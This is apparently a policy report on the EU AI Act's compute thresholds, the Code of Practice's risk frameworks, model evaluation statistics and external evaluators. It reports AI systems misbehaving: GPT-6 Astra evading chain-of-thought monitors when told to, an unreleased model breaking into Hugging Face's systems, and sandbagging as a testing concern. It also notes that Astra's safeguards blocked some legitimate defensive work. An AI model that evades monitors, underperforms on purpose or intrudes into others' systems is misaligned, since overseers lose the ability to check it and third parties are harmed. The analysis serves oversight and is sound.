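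Raising the threshold to 10^26 would only temporarily reduce the number of models in the upper tier. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected around 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with low and high scenarios of 10 and 80, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. On the middle projection, the tenfold increase would return the upper tier to roughly its mid-2025 size before it grew again, so a threshold meant to single out the leading models has to keep rising.

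A higher threshold may not make the law better at catching dangerous models. If developers need less compute each year to produce a dangerous ability, a fixed threshold misses more of the models that have it, which is a reason to lower the threshold. The growing number of models above it is a reason to raise it. The Act's definition favours raising it because it compares each model with the most advanced ones, although a model that could help someone build a weapon does not become safer when a better model comes out.

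Rebuttal and designation can correct the threshold when it wrongly includes or omits a model, but only one model at a time. This is manageable with a few dozen models in the upper tier, but with 300, the AI Office could spend much of its time deciding which ones to release.

### The review of the threshold

Under Article 51(3), as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, the Commission "shall" amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It can do so through a delegated act, which updates details of a law without a full legislative procedure. The Act contains no timetable or formula for these amendments. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a recommendation to move the threshold to 10^26 and review it periodically.

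Pressure to change the threshold began before the duties applied. According to MLex, a regulatory news service, France asked the Commission in a paper dated 20 January 2025 to update the threshold urgently, before 2 August. MLex's *Experts call for regular reviews, risk priorities for EU's code* (2025) reports that experts who had helped to draft the risk-related parts of the Code of Practice also called for a higher threshold in July 2025. Bertuzzi (2025) wrote that France and Germany wanted to ease the burden on their own companies, and that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision. The governments and the experts may therefore both support a new threshold without agreeing on what the upper tier is for.

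The Commission has studied the question but has not settled it. Its research centre convened a pool of experts from September 2024 to June 2025 and published six of their reports in October 2025, including Erben and colleagues' study of compute thresholds (JRC, 2025). The Commission planned to brief member states in September 2025 on how it would update the threshold.

In February 2026, an internal Commission note listed the threshold review among the year's priorities and moved work on the criteria for systemic risk down the list, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, Bertuzzi found that the Commission had still not committed to an update despite calls for one, and the threshold remains 10^25.

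### ESM3, a protein model outside the upper tier

None of the threshold changes now under discussion would help with specialised models that may be dangerous at much lower compute. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines one such model, made by the company EvolutionaryScale. ESM3 works with the sequence, structure and function of proteins. A user enters what is known about a protein, such as part of its amino acid sequence or keywords for its intended function, and the model fills in the rest. Scientists can use it to design proteins that don't exist in nature.

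The model comes in three sizes, with 1.4 billion, 7 billion and 98 billion parameters. Anyone can download the smallest. The other two are available only through an API with safety filters.

Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They base this judgement on the model's documentation, not on experiments. They also cite Peppin and colleagues, who think current biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real-world risk. The case for regulating ESM3 therefore depends on a plausible danger that nobody has measured.

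If the danger is real, the Act does little to address it under the Commission's interpretation. Under the Act, only a general-purpose model can have systemic risk, and ESM3 fails the Commission's test for general-purpose models because it produces amino acid sequences and three-dimensional coordinates, not language or pictures. The guidelines also treat models built only for weather or physical systems as too narrow to count as general-purpose, and a protein model looks similar.

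Compute does not bring ESM3 into the upper tier either. Qureshi and colleagues give 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP for the smallest version, which is well above the 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models, but this figure is almost certainly wrong. By the 6ND formula, their own numbers of 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens give

6 × (1.4 × 10^9) × (771 × 10^9) ≈ 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP

The higher figure probably belongs to the version with 98 billion parameters, which would be about nine times below the upper threshold. The smallest version, which is downloadable, appears to be fifteen times below the lower threshold. This weakens one of the remedies Qureshi and colleagues propose, dropping the language requirement from the guidelines, because the smallest version would still fail the compute part of the test even though a malicious user could obtain and run it most easily.

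Another reading of the Act would cover ESM3 without any amendment. The definition in Article 3(63) requires "significant generality" and a wide range of distinct tasks but does not mention language. ESM3 can generate sequences, predict structures, find a sequence that folds into a given shape and identify what a protein does, so it is a general-purpose model if generality within one field is enough. The Act's preamble offers some support, since under it models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale, should count as general. The European Commission also accepts that a model can exceptionally be general-purpose without meeting the Commission's test.

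The Commission could then designate ESM3 under Article 51(1)(b). Annex XIII includes biological sequences among the input and output types to consider, which Qureshi and colleagues take as a sign that legislators had biological risks in mind. The preamble also lists lower barriers to weapons development as a systemic risk.

This reading is weakest on generality. The preamble's examples of flexible output are text, audio, images and video, and the reference to biological sequences could mean only chatbots that also handle protein data. The Commission would also have to show that ESM3's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, which is easier if it compares ESM3 with other protein models than with the leading language models.

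Qureshi and colleagues regard designation as the easiest short-term remedy and would combine it with new guidelines that recognise generality within a specialised field. A more robust solution would be to amend Article 51 so that the Commission could designate any model that meets the Annex XIII criteria, even if it is not general-purpose, but the legislative process would be long. They also suggest adding biological models to the EU's export controls on dual-use goods, which would cover transfers out of the EU but not misuse within it.

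## Deciding in advance how much risk is acceptable

The provider of a model in the upper legal tier must assess and reduce its systemic risks, but the AI Act does not define how much risk may remain. Under the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues), each signatory decides this for itself and records it in a Safety and Security Framework before releasing the model. The framework covers all of a provider's upper-tier models, and a separate Model Report shows how the provider applied it to each one.

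### What the Framework contains and who approves it

The signatory must confirm its Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before it places the model on the market. A company that notifies the Commission on 15 March about a training run planned for May must therefore confirm its Framework by 12 April, before training starts.

A Framework is "confirmed" once it has the approvals that the company's own governance procedures require. The AI Office does not have to approve it, but the company must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. The Framework describes how the company assesses and reduces systemic risk, and includes:

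- the risk tiers or other criteria by which the company decides whether a risk is acceptable, with reasons;
- the safeguards it would need at each risk tier;
- forecasts of when its models will reach the next risk tier;
- the points at which it runs quick extra tests, such as a certain amount of training compute or a wider group of users;
- whether and how governments or other outsiders influence the decision to proceed;
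- who is responsible for managing the risks;
- how the company will update the Framework.

The company reviews the Framework every 12 months after release, or earlier if it has reason to think that the Framework is no longer adequate or that staff are not following it. A near miss involving another company's similar model can be reason enough. The review covers any breaches since the last one and considers whether the Framework suits the models the company expects to have over the next 12 months. Each update needs a version number, a date and an explanation of the changes.

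The public may see much less, because a signatory has to publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, criticises this rule because it limits outside scrutiny (CSET, 2025).

### Identifying risks and describing scenarios

Every signatory must assess four risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model could enable attacks or accidents with such weapons or materials, for example by reducing the expertise an attacker needs.
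- **Loss of control:** people could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model could enable large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model could help someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

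The company then looks for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Code's examples include risks to mental health, privacy, the environment and democratic processes. The company draws on incident records, experience with similar models and relevant information from the AI Office or its scientific panel.

A risk on this longer list must also meet the Act's definition of systemic risk. That definition ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities, a link that Hacker and colleagues criticise, and so excludes many harms that weaker models can cause equally well, such as ordinary discrimination in hiring software.

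For each risk, the company describes scenarios in which harm could occur. For cyber offence, one scenario might be that a criminal group with little technical skill uses the model to find an unknown flaw in hospital software and write a program that exploits it, then attacks hundreds of hospitals at once. The company uses the scenario to decide what to test, which here is whether the model can find the flaw and write the exploit without an expert's help.

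The company then estimates the probability and severity of the harm, using model evaluations and other evidence. It can express the estimate as a probability distribution or as a rating such as "moderate" or "critical".

### Setting risk tiers and a safety margin

A risk tier must be measurable and defined by what the model can do, although a company may add other measures, such as how the model tends to behave. At least one tier must be above the model's current level. The company must always set tiers for the four specified risks, but it may use different criteria for any other risk if tiers are unsuitable.

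The company has to explain how it uses the risk tiers to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. Its decision must include a safety margin in case the model becomes more capable after the assessment, the tests failed to bring out its full ability (under-elicitation), or users get around the safeguards.

If a risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, the company must reduce it before continuing with development, release or use. The company may have to delay or restrict the release, or withdraw a model already on the market. After adding safeguards, it repeats the assessment from the beginning.

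### An example for cyber offence

Suppose a provider defines a risk tier for models that can, without human help, find serious unknown flaws in well-defended software and write working exploits for them.

The provider tests the model on 40 browsers and server programs. Each has a serious flaw that became public only after the model's training data ends, so the model cannot have read about it. The model receives the software without a description of the flaw, and it solves a task if its exploit runs a command on the test machine. The provider considers the risk tier reached if the model's true success rate is at least 20%.

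Forty tasks give only a rough estimate of that rate. If the model solves four of them, or 10%, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 23% by Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions, so the true rate could be above the 20% limit. If it solves three, the interval ends just below 20%. Statistical error alone is a reason to act at four solved tasks. The provider sets its trigger lower, at two, because its testers may not have brought out the model's full ability and better tools may improve it after release.

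The model solves five tasks, so the provider treats the risk tier as reached. At this tier, the Framework requires that the public version refuse to write exploits, that a separate program block harmful requests that get past the refusals, and that only vetted security teams have access to the full capability.

The provider repeats the test on the public version while experts try to get around the safeguards. They obtain three working exploits, so the provider postpones the release and improves the safeguards. The experts then obtain none on a new set of 40 tasks, and the provider releases the public version. The true rate could still be as high as about 9%, but that is within the 20% limit.

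The vetted teams need a separate assessment because the safeguards on the public version do not apply to them. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, finds that evaluations of biological risk cover such trusted-access programmes less consistently than ordinary releases.

### OpenAI's Critical tier and GPT-6 Astra

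In July 2026, OpenAI described how its safety practices align with the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). Its main risk document, the *Preparedness Framework*, has two risk tiers for cybersecurity, High and Critical. It requires adequate safeguards before deployment for High models, and also during development for Critical models.

A model is Critical if, without human help, it can write working zero-day exploits of every severity for "many hardened real-world critical systems". A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of cyberattack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

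OpenAI first applied this tier in August 2026, to GPT-6 Astra. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that, based on early tests, OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. OpenAI restricted the model's access to networks and tools, began monitoring it during training and testing, and paused internal work that did not yet meet the new security requirements. Acting before it was certain gave OpenAI a safety margin, although it did not quantify that margin.

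Further tests confirmed the suspicion. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. Astra might have seen the answers in training, so OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

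OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more cyber requests and added monitoring that can stop unauthorised actions. In tests where people tried to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. OpenAI also initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would also block some legitimate defensive work.

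The company released Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after its first warning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports a weakness in one safeguard, the monitors that check the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought. Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes there, and it could evade the monitors when testers told it to. In other tests, it was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions. The Code would require a company to allow for a weaker monitor in its safety margin.

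OpenAI's tier is harder to measure than the 20% limit in the example, because the definition does not specify how many systems count as "many" or how well defended a "hardened" one must be. The decision to release also depends on judgement. OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but another company could accept the same test results and disagree.

### Forecasting the next risk tier

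For each risk that has tiers, the company must estimate in its Framework when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. A company whose best model is in the second of four tiers for cyber offence might forecast a 50% chance of reaching the third by June 2027 and a 90% chance by the end of 2028. It may give a range of dates instead, and may use surveys or forecasts produced with other providers. Either way, it must explain its assumptions and uncertainties.

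A forecast gives the company time to build safeguards before it needs them and to budget for the expensive ones. For example, OpenAI's new training monitor adds roughly 20% to the compute a run needs, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). A company that expects to need such a monitor next year can plan for the extra compute, but one that discovers the need during training may have to stop the run.

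Developers can also misjudge models they already have. During a test in 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model other than Astra broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not been running its new monitoring on the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. The Code sets no standard of accuracy for forecasts, but it requires the safety margin to take account of how accurate similar assessments have been. A company that has underestimated its models before should therefore leave a wider margin.

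Astra also exposed a gap in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which has no cybersecurity tier above Critical and so no next tier to forecast. The Code requires at least one tier that the model has not reached, so OpenAI would have to add one if it uses the same scale for its EU Framework. In August 2026, OpenAI said that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building.

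### Who is responsible for the risks

Commitment 8 of the Code requires signatories to assign four responsibilities for systemic risk. The Code presumes that a signatory has done this properly if it follows the arrangements below, as appropriate for the risks of its models.

| Responsibility | Task | Arrangement in the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Oversee how the company assesses and reduces risk | A committee of the supervisory board, or an independent council or board |
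| Ownership | Manage the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives in charge of the work that creates the risks, such as the head of research, with operational managers under them |
| Support and monitoring | Support and check risk management, and carry out risk assessments | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research or product development |
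| Assurance | Tell the supervisory board or another independent body whether the measures are adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with an audit team and outside help as appropriate |

The arrangement separates the executive who monitors the risks from the people who develop the models, because a head of product under pressure to release has a reason to judge the risks leniently. Small and medium-sized companies may use a simpler structure, such as assigning oversight to one board member.

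At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company recommends safeguards, management accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The committee fits the Code's description of oversight, but the advisory group may not fit the description of support and monitoring if some of its members also run research or products.

Companies must also give the people responsible for managing risk enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy risk culture. One sign of such a culture is that employees say in an anonymous survey that they are comfortable raising concerns.

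The Code does not specify how these duties fit into a particular company. The law firm Latham & Watkins warned in *EU AI Act* (2025) that the Code's compliance and audit structures may conflict with those a company already has. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) focuses on the four responsibilities because they need the most clarification. It interprets them using the Code's wording, related law and practice in other safety-critical industries, and provides a detailed checklist for assigning them. It also recommends first steps for meeting the requirements on resources and risk culture.

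### Should developers choose their own limits?

Signatories must justify their criteria, but the Code does not define an acceptable risk. In the cyber example, a competitor could set its limit at 40% and release the same model without any of the safeguards. Both companies would have followed their own Frameworks. The competitor would also save money and release its model sooner, and CSET warns that such commercial interests can get in the way of caution.

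Assessments from before the Code, cited by CSET, found that almost no developer had defined how much risk it would accept. The drafters still made the Code less prescriptive over successive drafts. Their third draft, in March 2025, removed key performance indicators to give providers more flexibility in meeting the Code's aims, according to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025).

CSET also partly defends the Code, arguing that a company that has written down its limits in advance cannot simply relax them when a model is ready for release. This does constrain companies, but only loosely, because a signatory may update its Framework, and the rule about confirming the Framework two weeks before release does not expressly cover updates. A company could therefore raise a limit shortly before a release, perhaps without the public ever learning of it, as long as it explained the change and sent the new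 version to the AI Office within five business days.

A regulator could set the same limits for everyone instead. The main objection is that the science is too young and the limits would soon be out of date. Samwald and colleagues write in the Code's preamble that finding the most effective safety methods "remains an evolving challenge", and they want companies to be free to use better ones. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench supports the objection, because a legal limit based on that benchmark could no longer distinguish Astra from a more capable successor.

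The objection is weaker against limits that describe a capability. OpenAI's definition of Critical was still usable when Astra arrived, even though one of the tests for it had become too easy. A regulator could put a similar definition in its rules and update the tests separately. The regulator would still have to decide what "many" and "hardened" mean, and companies would dispute the answer.

A limit on the probability of harm, such as a maximum yearly probability of a major cyberattack, would not go out of date as models improve. But nobody can yet estimate such probabilities reliably enough to show that a model meets the limit. A common limit of this kind would therefore be premature, though common capability limits for the four specified risks seem feasible now.

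The European Commission can challenge a company whose limits are too lax, because following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. The AI Office receives every signatory's unredacted Framework and can compare the companies' limits. The evidence behind those limits is harder to compare. For biological risks, GovAI finds that providers use different test methods, baselines and reporting formats, so similar results from two companies may not mean that their models are equally dangerous.

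## Evaluating a model for systemic risk

Article 55(1)(a) of the EU AI Act requires model evaluation with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including documented adversarial testing. It contains no list of tests, no sample size and no passing score.

The Code of Practice breaks this duty into steps. Under the measures that Samwald and colleagues drafted, a signatory gathers background information, chooses and runs tests, works out how harm could occur, estimates the risk and keeps monitoring the model after release. Its methods must be at least "state of the art", which the Code's glossary defines as going beyond best practice. A provider therefore can't defend a weak test on the grounds that its competitors use it too.

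### When to test

A signatory must complete a full assessment before it releases a model. It also runs lighter tests, often automated, at the trigger points in its Framework, both throughout development and after release. These tests don't have to meet the Code's standards for full evaluations, because they are meant to give early warning. If a model's score on a quick cyber test jumps from 5% to 30% halfway through training, the signatory may need to begin the full assessment then, while few people have access to the model.

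After release, the company must repeat the full assessment if it has reason to think that its case for accepting the risk no longer holds. Possible reasons include further training, new tools, more computing power per answer, an incident involving a similar model or a better test method. Letting a chatbot run code could therefore require a new assessment even though the model's parameters are the same. When the company makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the assessment before releasing the change. It may reuse the parts of earlier assessments that are still valid.

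The company must fully assess its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip an assessment if the model hasn't changed, if the model will stop being the company's most capable within a month because a more capable one will replace it, or if the model counts as "similarly safe" for every risk.

### Gathering information before the tests

The company first collects what the Code calls model-independent information, which applies to many models. It can search the literature and incident databases, study what competing models can do, interview experts, consult the people a risk would affect, and review training data for signs of tampering.

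Incident records can help a company decide which tests to run. For example, if they show that criminal groups usually break into hospital networks through publicly known flaws that nobody has repaired, a test limited to unknown flaws would miss the most likely route. The company should then add tasks with known flaws in outdated software.

### Choosing the tests

| Method | How it works | What speaks for it | Main weakness |
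|---|---|---|---|
| Automated benchmark | The model works through a fixed set of questions or tasks, and software scores the results | Cheap and easy to repeat at every trigger point | The answers may be in the training data, and knowing facts is not the same as being able to use them |
| Expert red-teaming | Specialists try to get dangerous help from the model or to get around its safeguards | Can find problems that nobody thought to put in a benchmark | Results depend on the specialists' skill and time, and are hard to reproduce |
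| Human uplift trial | One group attempts a task with the model and another without it | Directly measures how much the model helps people | Slow and expensive, and usually limited to harmless stand-ins for the dangerous task |
| Agent task | The model works through a long task by itself, using tools in an isolated environment | Closest to an autonomous attack or a loss of control | Expensive to build, and a faulty tool can make the model look weak |

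A benchmark is a sensible first filter. If a well-prepared model can't answer basic questions about a dangerous subject, an expensive trial is unlikely to find much. A high score is harder to interpret, so the company then needs a test closer to the harm. For biological weapons, this may be an uplift trial on a harmless laboratory task, because the concern is how much the model would help a person. Agent tasks suit cyber offence better, since a model can carry out much of an attack itself.

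The Code also requires open-ended testing, in which testers explore the model without a fixed list of tasks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an industry overview, presents its methods as a snapshot because the science is changing quickly.

A test has to measure the right thing, whatever method it uses. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), distinguishes construct validity (whether a metric measures what it is meant to measure) from external validity (whether the test reflects real conditions of use). A multiple-choice test on virology can be a valid measure of knowledge but a poor measure of what a novice could do in a laboratory. The Code requires external validity, accurate results within the test itself, and enough documentation for others to reproduce the results.

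A test's final result may not be enough to evaluate an agent. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) recommends evaluating the whole trajectory, the record of every step the agent took. An agent that fails because of one typing error near the end of an attack is more dangerous than one that never finds the target, though both score zero.

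### Bringing out the model's full ability

A model can score badly because it lacks an ability or because the testers didn't bring that ability out. Testers use elicitation to rule out the second explanation. They try different prompts, give the model more computing time and tools, and build scaffolding, which is software that helps the model plan and keep track of a long task. They may also train the model further on similar tasks.

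The Code sets two minimum levels of effort. Testers must match what the misuser in the risk scenario could do, so a scenario about a well-funded criminal group calls for more elicitation than one about a lone amateur. They must also match the tools and software that the model will have in expected use, because a provider learns little about a product with internet search by testing the model without it.

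Some signs of weak elicitation are visible in the test logs, such as the model refusing the task, running out of time or receiving error messages from a broken tool. The UK Government's *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard* therefore requires developers of agent tests to run them on a leading model and check the logs by hand for such faults. They must also show that a person or a leading model can complete at least one sample, since an impossible task would make every model look safe.

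Another warning sign is a score that rises sharply after a small change. If a better prompt takes a model from 5% to 25%, there is little reason to think that 25% is its limit. Testers should keep making changes until they bring only small gains, and the provider should leave a wider safety margin if the testers run out of time first.

A model may also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. The Code requires techniques that minimise this risk. Brief further training can help detect it, because a model that suddenly does well afterwards probably had much of the ability already.

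### How many trials are enough

Suppose a model fails a task in all of 20 independent trials. Its true success rate may still be well above zero. If the rate is p, the probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The bound is 13.9% for 20 trials and 3.0% for 100. A common shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of trials, which gives 15% and 3%. Wilson's method, used above for the cyber example, produces a two-sided interval with higher upper limits here, 16% and 3.7%.

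Whether 20 failures are enough depends on the limit the company's Framework sets for the model's success rate. Twenty failures with no successes rule out a true success rate of 20%, but not one of 10%. Ruling out 10% would take 29 trials without a success, and ruling out 1% would take 299.

The number of attempts matters as well. A model that solves a task 5% of the time in one attempt will solve it at least once in ten attempts with a probability of

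1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%

The table applies both calculations to a risk tier that begins at a 10% success rate per attempt.

| Successes | 95% upper bound for one attempt | Can the company rule out the risk tier? | Upper bound for at least one success in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 13.9% | No | 78% |
| 0 of 100 | 3.0% | Yes | 26% |
| 1 of 100 | 4.7% | Yes | 38% |
| 5 of 100 | 10.2% | No, by a narrow margin | 66% |

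A company that defines its risk tier by success within ten attempts could reach a different decision from the same data. With a 20% limit on that measure, even 100 failures without a success would not be enough to show that the model is below the limit. Success within ten attempts is the better measure for many cyberattacks, because an attacker can retry easily and see at once whether an exploit worked. It is less suitable where each failure wastes months of work or alerts the police.

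These calculations assume that the trials are independent and equally difficult, which is often untrue. A model that always solves one of 20 tasks and never solves the other 19 also has an average success rate of 5%, but ten attempts at each task would not raise its score. Similarly, 20 runs of each of five tasks provide less information than one run of each of 100 different tasks. It is safest to use many different tasks, run each one several times and report both rates.

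Uncertainty estimates are critical, according to guidance from an international network of evaluators published by UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute. Raza and colleagues propose reporting a bootstrap confidence interval with every score. A bootstrap repeatedly draws new samples from the observed results to measure how much the average varies. If the model never succeeded, every new sample also contains no successes, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%. The formula above is a better choice for dangerous abilities, where zero is a common result.

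Uplift trials need large groups for the same reason. Suppose 4 of 20 people complete a laboratory task without the model and 8 of another 20 complete it with the model. The difference is 20 percentage points, with an approximate 95% interval of −8 to 48, so the model may not help or may help a lot. With 100 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval narrows to between 8 and 32 points. If the Framework places a model in a higher risk tier at an uplift of 10 points, even the larger trial leaves it uncertain whether the model has reached that tier, and a cautious company would assume it has.

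### Testing with and without safeguards

A test without safeguards measures what the model could do if someone stole it or got around its restrictions, and it helps the developer decide which safeguards the model needs. Testers often run this test on a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse requests. A test with safeguards better reflects what ordinary users can obtain, but a low score may only mean that the testers gave up too early.

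Under the Code, a company must compare the risk from the fully elicited model with the risk after safeguards, and test the safeguards under attack. The more the decision to release depends on a safeguard, the more thoroughly the company has to test it. If the model could not cause the harm even without safeguards, a brief check is enough.

OpenAI tested both GPT-6 Astra's ability to write exploits and its safeguards. Astra's refusal rate was 91.5%, a large improvement on the 59% of its predecessor, Sol, but a persistent attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt had the same independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 59%. For Sol, it would be over 99%. Real attempts are not independent, since some requests are much easier to disguise than others, and a model that complies may still give poor help. Even so, the refusal rate alone would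 not justify a release. Monitoring that cuts off an account after a few suspicious requests adds a lot of protection because it limits the number of attempts.

OpenAI's exploit test is also small, with only 20 recently disclosed flaws. Each flaw is worth five percentage points, and the difference between one model scoring 15 out of 20 and another scoring 12 could easily be due to chance. The small sample matters less when comparing Astra with Sol, because Astra did much better.

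### From test results to an estimate of risk

Test results are only one part of a risk estimate. The company also has to model how the AI's abilities could lead to harm, starting from the scenarios it wrote earlier.

Suppose analysts expect 20 criminal groups a year to try the hospital attack with the model's help. They believe that one in four groups that got such help would complete the attack. If the safeguards fail 3% of groups' attempts to obtain help, the upper bound after 100 failed tests, the expected number of attacks is

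20 × 0.03 × 0.25 = 0.15 per year

After only 20 failed tests, the upper bound is about 14% and the result rises to 0.7 per year, so the extra 80 tests may change the decision. They don't improve the other two numbers, which come from incident records and expert opinion and could be several times too high or too low. The Code accepts ratings such as "unlikely" and "high impact" partly for this reason, but a company that uses them should still write down the numbers it had in mind so that others can check whether the rating follows from the tests.

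### Relying on a similarly safe model

A company may reduce its testing for a risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must either have been through the full assessment, with its Model Report already at the AI Office, or have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025. The company must also have no reason to think that the reference model's risks are unacceptable, and it must know that model well. The Code presumes that a company knows its own models well.

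The new model must not create a materially different risk scenario. Its scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from negligible differences, and nothing known about its design or safeguards may suggest a material increase in risk. If the reference model later no longer qualifies as a reference, the company has six months to find another or complete the assessments it skipped.

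This route makes sense for a smaller or cheaper version of a model that the company has already tested thoroughly. The new version still gets basic tests, and the company has more time to test riskier models.

The exemption is weakest when benchmarks are saturated. If the reference model scores 100%, no successor can score higher, so a much more capable model would appear to be equally safe. The requirement that the benchmarks be state of the art should prevent this, but a company has little incentive to replace a benchmark that exempts it from work. The date rule is also generous, because a model from before July 2025 can serve as a reference without the Code's full assessment.

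### When external evaluators are required

The Code requires independent external evaluators to test a model for each systemic risk during the full assessment, in addition to the company's own tests. External testing isn't required for a similarly safe model, or when a company has looked for evaluators early enough, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and still can't find anyone qualified. In the second case, the company must allow for the additional uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

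External evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience testing models and adequate information security. They must also agree to protect confidential information. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, values outside assessments because they can confirm a company's claims, provide a check that uses independent methods and supply expertise the company lacks.

For the tests to be useful, evaluators need more than a login to the finished chatbot. The Code provides for access, as appropriate, to:

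- versions with the fewest safeguards;
- the model's written reasoning;
- its internal activity and raw outputs;
- relevant training data and earlier test results;
- enough computing power and engineering support to repeat tests and fix faults.

The company may not store or analyse the evaluators' test inputs and outputs without their permission. Otherwise it could learn what the tests contain and train the model to pass them.

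The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods, but does not set a fixed minimum. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, 2026) find that outside evaluators often receive limited access and information and little time. They criticise the Code for not defining "appropriate" access, and propose three levels of access that match the Code's standards. Common levels would let readers check whether two evaluators who both found nothing had comparable access.

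After release, unless the model is similarly safe, the company must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. If the evaluators follow the company's disclosure rules, it may not retaliate against them by legal or technical means, and it can normally delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days. These protections are in the Code's measure on monitoring after release, so evaluators who test a model before release may need to negotiate similar terms in their contracts.

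### Who counts as independent

The Code's definition excludes evaluators who depend on the provider financially, operationally or through its management. Evaluators must also be free from the provider's control when they reach conclusions. The definition does not specify how much income from the provider creates financial dependence, or how recently an evaluator may have worked there.

The AI Office is developing a system to fill these gaps by scoring external evaluators on qualification and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports that experts from 19 organisations discussed the proposal at an online workshop on 15 July 2026. They broadly welcomed it but raised concerns, and suggested clearer criteria for financial and management independence. The AI Office published its response on 21 October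 as its current view, which it says may change. The scoring system would not apply to experts the Commission appoints for its own evaluations, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) for the workshop.

Evaluators have begun to write their own standards, including AEF-1 from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that many of the Forum's members share funders and staff with the AI industry and charities close to it. A second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), argues that AEF-1's employment check overlooks recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. In its hypothetical example, a founder gives his shares in an AI company to his sister, sets up an evaluation organisation and receives a lucrative job offer from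 her while he is testing the company's model.

Shared funders do not prove a finding wrong. In a young field, most people with the necessary skills have worked for or with a developer, so a ban on all such ties would leave few evaluators. Job offers are easier to deal with, because a rule can require evaluators to disclose them and wait before accepting. The hardest problem in Bak-Coleman's list is future access. An evaluator who wants another invitation has a reason to be lenient, and a company can choose somebody else next time without explanation. The Code's ban on legal and technical retaliation probably does not cover that choice. Funding from outside the company would help only partly, because the evaluator would still need access to the next model.

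### Embedded evaluations

External evaluators often see a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests at that stage could not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A developer may use a model internally for months before releasing it, and the risk also depends on how well the company monitors the model then. The Code's trigger points cover this period, but the lighter tests at those points don't require external evaluators.

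One proposed solution is to place evaluators inside the company. The European Commission's *Call for participants* for a January 2027 workshop defines an embedded evaluation as one in which independent evaluators have employee-like access to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. The AI Office asks what extra qualifications these evaluators need, how long they should stay, and who settles disputes about the scope of their work. It also asks what they may publish, on what grounds a company may delay or redact their findings, and whether evaluators should rotate or wait before taking a job at the company.

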